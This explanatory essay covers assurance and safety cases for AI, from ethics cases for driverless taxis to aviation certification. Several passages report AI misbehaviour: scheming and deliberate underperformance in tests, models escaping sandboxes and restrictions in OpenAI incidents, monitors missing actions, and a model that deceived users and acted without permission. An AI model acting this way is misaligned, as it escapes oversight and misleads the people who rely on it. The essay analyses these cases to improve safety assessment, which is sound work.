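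The top claim is that the use of the taxis will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the service. They take this idea from the social contract tradition in philosophy. A rival taxi company might object to any driverless service, but its objection is reasonable only if the company could justify it to others who also want fair terms.

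Four principles from medical ethics support the top claim: justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm) and respect for human autonomy. Justice comes directly beneath the top claim because it concerns how the service distributes benefits, risks and limits on autonomy. The other three principles supply the information needed to assess that distribution.

For beneficence, the developer lists who gains from the taxis and shows what kind of benefit each group receives, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. Trials could show whether journeys become easier, and interviews could show how much passengers care. The developer also has to keep checking after launch that the benefits are real. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

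The non-maleficence branch requires similar evidence about harms, judged by their severity rather than importance. A crash record like Waymo's would support a claim about injuries, but the branch also covers stress, invasion of privacy, economic exclusion and poorer detection of pedestrians whose group is missing from the training data. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure many non-physical harms, and how much of them to tolerate, are still open questions.

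For autonomy, the developer has to show that the taxis don't manipulate or deceive people, that they respond to what people care about, and that someone can stop them if they malfunction. A woman travelling alone at night, for example, may not want her taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. Evidence for this branch includes consultation with passengers and tests of the emergency controls.

Affected people should also be able to give informed consent or opt out. Pedestrians can hardly avoid public streets, so Porter and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy regulator could consent for them. The argument could be circular if the same regulator uses the case to decide whether to approve the taxis, because its approval would be part of the evidence for approval. Consultation with residents' representatives would be better evidence.

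Transparency supports all four branches. The developer has to give people enough true, relevant and clear information about the taxis, and the decisions behind them, to judge the other claims.

### Weighing gains and losses between groups

The developer records the results of the three supporting branches in tables, or "matrices", which the justice branch then compares. A simplified version for the taxis might look like this:

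| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Little control over the route or fellow passengers |
| Pedestrians and residents | Perhaps safer streets and cleaner air | Injury, stress, cameras in the street | No way to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | No way to opt out |
| Developer and operator | Revenue | Legal claims, damage to reputation | None |

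Under PRAISE, a large gain for one group does not automatically cancel a loss for another. Suppose the service saves 200,000 passengers £50 a year each and costs 300 taxi drivers £20,000 a year each. The passengers gain £10 million and the drivers lose £6 million, so a simple sum favours the service. It is still unacceptable under PRAISE as it stands, because the drivers bear a risk and get nothing in return. A levy on fares could raise £7 million a year for the drivers and still leave the passengers £3 million better off. Someone would then have to judge whether about £23,000 a year per driver makes up for the loss of a trade.

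Porter and colleagues also rule out leaving a group uncompensated if it bears risk for minimal benefit, and unduly limiting the autonomy of anyone who bears risk. If the developer can't remove such a combination, their working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system. The developer must then check that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities. For example, passengers might benefit on average even though wheelchair users can't get into the taxis or poorer residents have to go further to find affordable transport.

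Finally, a team from several disciplines and the affected groups, or their representatives, discuss what remains. They repeatedly check their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts against each other, and adjust the plan until they can all endorse it. The philosopher John Rawls called the result of such a process "reflective equilibrium". The parties might accept the taxis on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and the operator pays to retrain drivers.

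Such an agreement is useful evidence for the top claim, but residents with little time or advice may accept unfair terms, and a rival company may refuse fair ones. Porter and colleagues want an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful interests from dominating. They also say equilibrium requires that no party has to make "unpalatable compromises", which, taken literally, would give every participant a veto. This is stricter than their definition of acceptability, which discounts unreasonable objections. A regulator therefore needs to know whether the meeting ended in agreement, who objected and why, and how the developer answered.

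### Stating whose safety comes first

PRAISE sets the principles in advance. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* lets the developer choose the principles, but requires the developer to state them and show how they shaped the design.

British law requires developers to reduce the overall risk from a system until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Several designs may meet this requirement while placing the risk on different people. Suppose human drivers injure 30 pedestrians and 20 passengers over a given distance. One driverless design would cut each figure by 15, to 15 pedestrians and five passengers. Another would injure ten of each. Both designs injure 20 people, so total injuries would not distinguish them, but pedestrians have good reason to prefer the second.

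Menon and Alexander call such priorities "risk profiles" and describe ten. The designs in this example correspond to "fairness in improvement" and "fairness in outcome". Other profiles prioritise the most likely accidents, the most severe ones, or harm to a chosen group. The developer selects a profile, turns it into design requirements and provides evidence that the car meets them. The evidence includes test results, audits of the development process and an analysis of how learning or changes in the car's surroundings might affect its behaviour.

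The developer also has to show that its priorities fit the law and the social and ethical norms of the place where the car will drive. In one example, a developer fears that being the first to injure a child would damage its reputation, so it makes the car prioritise avoiding children over adults. In Germany this would conflict with the transport ministry's policy against classifying people by age, and the developer's claim to fit local norms would fail however well the car performed.

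Menon and Alexander allow for self-interested motives like this one so that the case can include the real reasons for a design. This seems optimistic, since few companies would volunteer that they chose a design to reduce insurance claims. An inspector can still compare the risks to each group under the chosen design with those under the alternatives, whatever motive the company gives.

### Building the case during development

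The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed a more general method, now called trustworthy and ethical assurance. A project team chooses its own ethical goal, such as fairness, and builds the case as it works. Burr and Leslie describe a cycle of reflection, action and justification that continues from planning until the team withdraws the system.

Their example is a tool that helps hospital staff decide which patients are most at risk of getting worse. The goal is to advance health equity, which the team has to define for that hospital and its patients. If many local patients have poor working conditions, the team should ask at the planning stage whether the data include the risks these cause. A gap found then is much easier to fix than one an auditor finds after launch.

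Some of the team's claims are about the system and others are about the project, such as "we consulted a panel of experts to check our data for bias". That claim can be true even if the panel missed the bias, so a regulator should check that a case doesn't consist mainly of claims about meetings and impact assessments.

Evidence about results can mislead too. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is right for 98 patients out of 100. The other two are the only patients from one group, so the tool is wrong for everyone in that group. The 98% figure is accurate, but the warrant that overall accuracy is a good guide to accuracy for each group is false.

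Better evidence would take a much larger study. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need to test the tool on about 300 patients from the smaller group, without an error, to show at 95% confidence that it errs for fewer than 1% of them. If that group makes up 2% of all patients, the developer would need a sample of about 15,000, or would have to recruit from the group deliberately.

The method also takes time. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, which describes a free tool for building assurance cases, says that the work ideally involves many stakeholders and repeated deliberation, and that this can be a barrier for large or scattered teams.

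### Which claims can be proved, measured or only defended

The lowest claims in a case, which rest directly on evidence, need different kinds of support. The table gives examples for the taxi service.

| Claim | Best support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A request to stop always produces a command to stop safely | Proof about the decision software | Whether the button and brakes work |
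| The software releases camera recordings only to approved recipients | Proof about the program that releases them | Whether staff can copy them another way |
| The taxis injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers | Crash records | Whether the record applies to the current software |
| The taxis detect wheelchair users as reliably as other pedestrians | Test data | How well the tests represent the city's streets |
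| The list of affected groups is complete | Judgement after consultation | Groups that nobody thought of |
| The drivers' compensation is adequate | Judgement with stated reasons | Whether others would weigh the loss differently |

Proof covers only a small part of the case, and even claims that rest on data involve some judgement. If the taxis detect 99.9% of pedestrians and 99.8% of wheelchair users, they miss wheelchair users twice as often, and somebody has to decide whether they still detect wheelchair users "as reliably" as pedestrians.

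Which affected groups to list is a matter of judgement, because a system's effects have no natural boundary. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include the miners who dig up minerals for the taxis, the workers who label training images, and future generations. A narrow list makes the case manageable, but it can make a harmful service look acceptable by leaving out people it harms.

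Some judgements are better defended than others. "The board considers the compensation adequate" gives a regulator nothing to examine. A defended judgement would state what drivers earn now, which other compensation schemes the developer considered, what the drivers said about them and why it chose this one.

### Whether anyone can certify a trade-off

A sceptic might say that nobody can certify an ethical trade-off as correct, however well it is defended. An engineer can certify that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes because a load test would expose a mistake, but no test would expose a mistake in the judgement that cheaper fares are worth more cameras in the street. Putting that judgement in a diagram next to crash statistics may make it look more objective than it is.

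Supporters of ethics cases can accept most of this. Burr and Leslie promise only "reviewable" assurance, and *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, adds "contestable". On this view, the case opens the trade-off to challenge by stating who gains, who loses and why the developer finds this acceptable. A taxi driver could then point out that the promised retraining course has no places, or that the figures leave out part-time drivers.

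The objection would also count against ordinary safety approvals, which depend on a judgement about tolerable risk. An ethics case differs in degree, because it depends on more such judgements and people disagree about them more.

The reply is convincing only if the people affected can read the case and get it changed. A developer that shows the case only to the regulator, or publishes 400 pages of diagrams, gives residents little chance to challenge it. Menon and Alexander also accept a limit on the top claim, which is that nobody can definitively call a vehicle "100% ethical". A certificate for the taxis should therefore name the requirements they met, as for the care robot, and add only that the trade-offs have survived informed challenge.

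### What a regulator could reject

A regulator with such a case can refuse approval because of a specific fault, without having to show that the whole service is unethical. Possible grounds include:

- A claim has no definite meaning, such as "the service is fair" with no definition of fairness.
- The case omits a group that the service clearly affects.
- The evidence is accurate but does not support the claim, like the figure of 98%.
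- A proof relies on an assumption that is false in the city concerned.
- A group bears risk without benefit or compensation.
- The developer's priorities conflict with a public minimum standard.
- The developer has no plan for monitoring and reassessment, which the ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, includes among the things a case should demonstrate.

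It is harder for a regulator to justify rejecting the trade-off itself, because informed people can disagree about it in good faith. The regulator would have strong grounds if the developer had ignored a less harmful option at a similar cost, or had never consulted the people who bear the risk. Otherwise the regulator would be replacing the developer's judgement with its own, and should publish its reasons so that people can challenge them too.

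A fault in one part of the case need not stop the whole service. If tests show that the taxis often miss wheelchair users after dark, the regulator could approve them for daytime use only. The developer would then have to change the context of the top claim to match.

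## How much confidence an assurance case can justify

A regulator could read the whole case for the bill-paying agent, find no fault in it, and still not know how confident to be in the top claim. Each piece of evidence leaves some doubt, and a large case may contain hundreds of pieces. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who work on critical systems, have developed Assurance 2.0, one of the fullest methods for judging how much doubt is left.

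### Logic and evidence before numbers

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) aim for "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This is less than certainty, since a sensor can still fail and good evidence can mislead.

Assessors first check whether the sub-claims, if true, would guarantee the claim above them. The agent's case fails this check because its sub-claims don't cover a misread bill. To make the argument valid, the developer has to add a "side-claim" that payments can go wrong only in the ways the sub-claims cover. This side-claim is false, but writing it down lets critics challenge it.

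Evidence never implies a claim with that kind of certainty, so assessors ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose judges read 3,000 of the agent's conversations and find no undue pressure. A harmless agent would produce this result 95% of the time, but a manipulative one would produce it 60% of the time, because the judges miss subtle pressure. An assessor who started out 50% sure that the agent was harmless should now be only about 61% sure. If the judges were good enough that a manipulative agent would pass only 5% of the time, the assessor should be 95% sure.

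Assessors then search for defeaters, specific doubts that would weaken part of the case if they proved correct. *Assurance 2.0* keeps the defeaters and the answers to them in the case itself, so readers can see which doubts the developer considered. Defeaters come in three types. For the claim about pressure, a file of complaints from frightened users would rebut the claim directly. Proof that the judges were careless would undermine the evidence. The discovery that all 3,000 conversations were with researchers, and none with lonely or confused customers, would leave the evidence intact but show that it doesn't support the claim.

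An unanswered defeater makes the claim it attacks "unsupported", along with every claim above it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. Assessors assign a probability to the whole case only after its defeaters have been dealt with in one of these ways.

### How small doubts add up

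Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues tried the method on part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cybercrime. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines the claim that a company would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more, and the company switches the model off within another day. Each sub-claim needs its evidence to be right and a side-claim about that evidence to be true. One further side-claim states that the three steps follow each other without delay. The top claim needs all seven of these components to hold.

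If the seven components are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of the confidences in each component. Barrett, Fox and colleagues first chose illustrative values between 60% and 90%, whose product was about 17%. A more cautious method, which works even when the components are correlated, adds up the doubts about each component. Here the doubts total 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero.

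For an overall confidence of 95%, the seven components may share only 5% of doubt, or about 0.7% each. Each component therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%, and the product method gives the same answer (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). The same calculation for longer arguments looks like this:

| Components, all necessary | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Overall confidence if each is at 99% (product) | The same, adding up doubts |
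|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 82% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 37% | 0% |

With 100 components, the assessor can have at most a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong about each. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure about whether staff will follow an emergency procedure under pressure, which is one of the defeaters in the example.

The calculated confidence also usually falls when a developer improves an argument by splitting a vague claim into five precise ones, because the argument then has more components. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, which brings back the subjectivity that the calculation was supposed to control.

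The individual probabilities are subjective too. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest having language models act as a panel of experts. Anyone could then rerun the panel and inspect its reasoning, but a panel can give the same wrong answer every time.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. In the example, refuting the doubt about whether monitoring works in time would raise the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about the emergency procedure would raise it only to 20%. A developer with limited staff would therefore have reason to investigate the monitoring doubt first.

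### Independent lines of argument

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, had stopped recommending these two calculations for general use. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) still treats Barrett's example as a case where the calculations fit, because the company has to complete every step in time. But sub-claims can support a claim in other ways, and some of these make high confidence much easier to reach.

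One way to raise confidence in a claim is to support it with two methods that have different weaknesses. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code (code that should never run), and a separate analysis of the program's text makes her 90% confident. If the methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so her confidence rises to 99.5%.

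If every component had two such lines, each line would need a confidence of only about 91.5% instead of 99.3% with seven components, and about 97.7% instead of 99.95% with 100.

The 99.5% figure assumes that the two methods are independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply it by the assessor's confidence that they are. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%. This seems too low, since testing alone gave 95%, and a second piece of favourable evidence shouldn't reduce confidence in the claim. If the methods overlap completely, the assessor still has the 95% from testing, and allowing for that gives about 99% overall. The more serious risk is a common flaw that makes both methods wrong at once, because then even the 95% was unjustified.

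### An outside review of a case for Gemini

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case in 2025 that appears to have this kind of redundancy. It concerns "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked at least one of these abilities. If an assessor were 80% confident that the model lacked the first ability and 80% confident that it lacked the second, and the two judgments were independent, the assessor could be 96% confident that it lacked at least one.

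A second team, led by Barrett, examined this case from outside. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. They weighed the test results using confirmation theory, which formalises the weighing described above.

They found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claims that, on tasks the company had designed, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the particular kinds of situational awareness measured. The tests only weakly supported the claims that mattered, which were that the model lacked these abilities in actual use. Weak support means that a model with these abilities might well have produced similar test scores, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro had them.

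The redundancy was also weaker than it looked, because both halves of the argument relied on how the model behaved in tests, and the company had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. If there were a 10% chance that it was, confidence would stay at about 90% however many similar tests the company added, unless it also had other kinds of evidence.

The reviewers gave verbal grades instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the weighing found it valuable but said its outputs were not directly useful. This part of Assurance 2.0 was therefore more useful for disciplining the reviewers' thinking than for measurement.

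The reviewers found some other problems without using probability theory. The case didn't define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment" but didn't make clear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment.

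They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could get a harmful change approved. But they show that one approved change can be enough, which would leave a saboteur with less to conceal.

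Bloomfield helped invent the method that the review applied, and some of the faults the review lists are departures from that method's conventions. But the undefined terms and missing descriptions would be faults under any method.

### Objections to safety cases

In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating confidence. According to Barrett, Fox and colleagues, the two researchers found that the methods could give implausible results, and that supporters of the methods illustrated them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against history.

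A confidence calculation can hide an uncontrolled hazard. When sub-claims cover separate hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method averages the confidence in each sub-claim, weighted by that hazard's share of the risk. Suppose a machine has 100 hazards of equal weight. Engineers are 99% confident that they have controlled each of 99 hazards and have done nothing about the last. The average is 98%, which looks reassuring to anyone who doesn't know about the last hazard.

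Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not reach that stage, because assessors must check the logic first, and an uncontrolled hazard leaves the top claim unsupported. They also argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not apply to the newer method. This answers the complaint about implausible results but not the demand for validation. Validating the method would require showing that claims rated at 95% are true about 95% of the time, which would take a long record of past cases and their outcomes.

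Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had an unfavourable opinion of them and only one had a favourable opinion. Some practitioners use a simpler tally, such as "eight of ten defeaters resolved", but the two unresolved defeaters may be the ones that matter, and a team that searches harder for defeaters may get a worse score.

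Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. They also use the space shuttle Challenger to show that numbers can mislead. Its managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about seals in cold weather.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in 2011. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and pass over evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The search for defeaters partly answers her objection, though a team that wants to launch its product may not search hard. The Gemini reviewers took her advice and wrote three "counter-cases" against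 deployment. Reviewers asked to argue against deployment have their own bias, but a regulator who reads both sides can judge the system better than one who reads only the developer's.

Reviewing an assurance case takes time, and developers are in a hurry to release their models. One round of the Gemini review took about four person-months, with little help from the company.

A notorious failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger properly. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People had treated the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they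 had already reached.

Logical checks offer little protection when engineers wrongly believe that they have controlled a hazard, because they will mark the sub-claim as supported and the argument above it will be valid. Supporters of safety cases can fairly say that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that somebody preparing a good one would have gone to look at the pipe. But the regulator usually sees only the document, which can make a bad case hard to distinguish from a good one.

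Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that writing a good assurance case used to show that the writers understood the system, but developers now work faster and can have an AI system draft the documents. A good case may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than it once was. The researchers propose that whoever decides on deployment should have to explain the argument, predict what the system will do and say what they don't understand. They have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

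Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in conventional safety engineering, make a broader complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) use the term "safety case" but follow too little of the practice behind it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Frontier AI developers tend to start a safety case when the model is finished, and to argue in it that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the developer has built.

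Developers don't design a language model's abilities the way engineers design an engine, so they have to test the finished model, but they still make choices that affect its hazards. Feakins and colleagues mention changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and considering before development whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. An assurance case could record those choices and the reasons for them.

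### Developers' claims and the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed several unauthorised actions by its models. The most serious began in a cybersecurity evaluation in July and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

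OpenAI's main published commitments did not cover the July breach. The model was under evaluation and had not been released to anyone, so the breach didn't contradict a claim about deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards against those risks during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally.

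A developer has to make the evaluation of a model's hacking abilities safe before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. The developer finds that out by letting the model try to hack, and the safeguards the framework requires depend on the results.

The evidence was worse for other claims. In August OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs because it considered them the highest-risk work. The breach shows that evaluations were also risky enough to need close monitoring, though one breach can't prove that they are riskier. The incidents directly contradicted the assumption that isolated test environments, or "sandboxes", would contain the models. The second escape happened after OpenAI had announced stronger containment.

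| Claim or assumption | Scope | Effect of the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes will contain the models | Training and evaluation | Contradicted in July and again in September |
| Internal deployments and large training runs are the highest-risk work | OpenAI's choice of what to monitor | Weakened |
| Risks are sufficiently low before deployment at the High level | Deployed models | Not covered |
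| A new monitor misses only low-severity actions | A few replayed internal sessions | Not covered |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming | One Google model, used internally | Not covered |

OpenAI made the claim about the new monitor in July 2026, when it explained why it was restoring an internal model that had taken misaligned actions. It had replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with better monitoring. The monitor caught considerably more of the actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. This is reasonable evidence that the monitor catches behaviour like what OpenAI had already seen. It is little evidence of whether the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, and no evidence of how it would perform in an evaluation outside those situations.

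Anthropic has published risk reports on the chance that its models would sabotage their users' or developers' work, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed them. In the first, published in 2025, Anthropic judged the risk that such actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible, and METR broadly agreed. Lesser incidents can't refute a claim about catastrophes, but they can count against its premises, for example if the argument relies on containment or on people noticing misconduct in time. A regulator who compares such a report with events should therefore focus on the premises.

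Unfavourable evidence did change some decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as people intend. In September it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that the model deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These are ethical failures as much as safety failures, and internal tests found them before release.

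### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed moving the safety argument to an earlier stage. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

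The guidelines address several doubts that outsiders had raised about finished models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition blocks further work. They should also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model, keep records that nobody can alter, and have a monitor that can pause a training run automatically.

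This partly does what Feakins and colleagues want, since it ties the argument to decisions made during development. But to turn a list of safeguards into a safety case, someone still has to state how much risk of an escape is acceptable and argue that these safeguards keep the risk below that level. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a case that met them in full could have left out the July evaluation.

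By November OpenAI had widened its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The company concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

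Several layers of protection, like several lines of argument, justify less confidence if they tend to fail together. If a sandbox and a monitor each failed to stop one escape attempt in 100, and failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. But a model able to find a gap in the sandbox may also be better than most at hiding its actions from the monitor, and then the figure could be much closer to one in 100.

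## Aircraft-level safety as a benchmark for AI

OpenAI compares its planned safety cases for training to those used in aviation, and Charisi and colleagues used autopilots as their benchmark nine years earlier. People usually quote aviation's standard as one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Before applying that figure to AI, a regulator should know where it came from and how engineers meet it.

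### Where one in a billion comes from

*AMJ 25.1309*, guidance that Europe's national aviation authorities once shared, starts from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of those accidents. The authorities thought it reasonable to expect new designs to do no worse, so they allowed all system failures together to cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours.

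Nobody could check a design against that total without analysing every system on the aircraft together. The authorities therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it. They then divided the total equally between these conditions, as Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains:

(1 in 1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

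The figure thus limits a single way of failing, such as a jammed rudder, not the aircraft's overall risk. It also depends heavily on the assumption of 100 failure conditions. An aircraft with 1,000, each exactly at the limit, would have a serious accident caused by its systems every million hours on average, ten times as often as the authorities intended.

Regulators call a failure this rare "extremely improbable". In a second guide, Sassofia (2024) explains that nobody expects such a failure in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a single condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. All 100 conditions together would cause about six accidents.

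### Rigour in place of a measured failure rate

Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. Engineers classify each failure by the effect it would have on the aircraft and the people in it. The table shows Lohn's approximate limits for each level.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
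| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The development assurance level sets how rigorously a function must be developed and checked. *AMC 20-189* (2020), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), defines development assurance as the planned actions that give adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. Development assurance therefore covers validation as well as verification.

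Aircraft makers follow a software standard called DO-178C. It has 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C, 26 for level D and none for level E. Someone other than the developer must check 30 of the level A objectives. Developers must be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code, so that the code covers every requirement and includes nothing without a reason.

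Level A also has a demanding test rule, which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose panels on the wing should open after landing if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has armed the panels or the engines are in reverse. These three conditions have eight combinations, and satisfying the rule takes at least four well-chosen tests. Passing them is good evidence that the code handles the three conditions correctly, but it wouldn't reveal that somebody had forgotten a fourth condition.

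None of this work measures how often the software fails. Lohn quotes DO-178C's warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they quantify random hardware failures. When engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they use failure rates for parts that wear out or break, such as pumps and sensors, and rely on level A development for the software. Aircraft software has never demonstrated a failure rate of one in a billion, so it sets no precedent for demanding that AI software do so.

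### Testing the benchmark argument

The argument for holding AI to the standard of aircraft usually runs like this:

- Aircraft fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours.
- Verification before they enter service shows this.
- AI systems are similar enough to aircraft for the same kind of verification to work.
- Regulators can therefore require the same level of verified assurance for AI.

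Aircraft are extremely safe, but the claim about their failure rate is wrong if it refers to whole aircraft. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights last two hours on average, that is one fatal accident from any cause in about 12 million hours. A regulator who allowed an entire AI system only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would demand a rate more than 80 times lower.

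The claim may be true of individual failure conditions, but service records can hardly confirm it. By the 3/n rule, confirming it would take three billion flight hours without the failure, or about 37 years of flying by all the world's airlines.

Tests before service can't confirm it either, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. John Downer, who studies how experts judge dangerous technologies, explains in *Rational Accidents* (2024) why people are still right to trust airliners. He argues that aircraft makers change their designs slowly, so each new model shares most of its features with models that have flown for many millions of hours. Investigators have studied the crashes of those earlier models in detail, and engineers have removed the causes. On this account, a new airliner's safety comes mostly from earlier designs and what engineers learned from crashes that killed people.

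Concorde shows how little anyone can know about the safety of an unusual design with a small fleet. It carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but the fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so one crash in 2000 gave it one of the worst safety records of any airliner.

A defender of development assurance could reply that a long record is useful only if the new software is at least as good as the old, and that manufacturers use DO-178C to ensure this. Downer's argument allows for the standard being useful, but implies that it would give much less confidence in a machine with no predecessors. Aviation will soon face this problem with electric air taxis. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the limit of one in a billion to those that carry passengers over congested areas, though they have new kinds of propulsion and almost no service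 record.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A familiar design can also give false confidence. The 737 first flew in 1967, and its record was good when Boeing launched the MAX version 50 years later. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

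The software met its requirements, but those requirements rested on a faulty assumption. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In the table above, that class permits one failure per 100,000 hours, and it let Boeing rely on one sensor at a time. In fact, the pilots faced several alarms at once, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals before the first crash.

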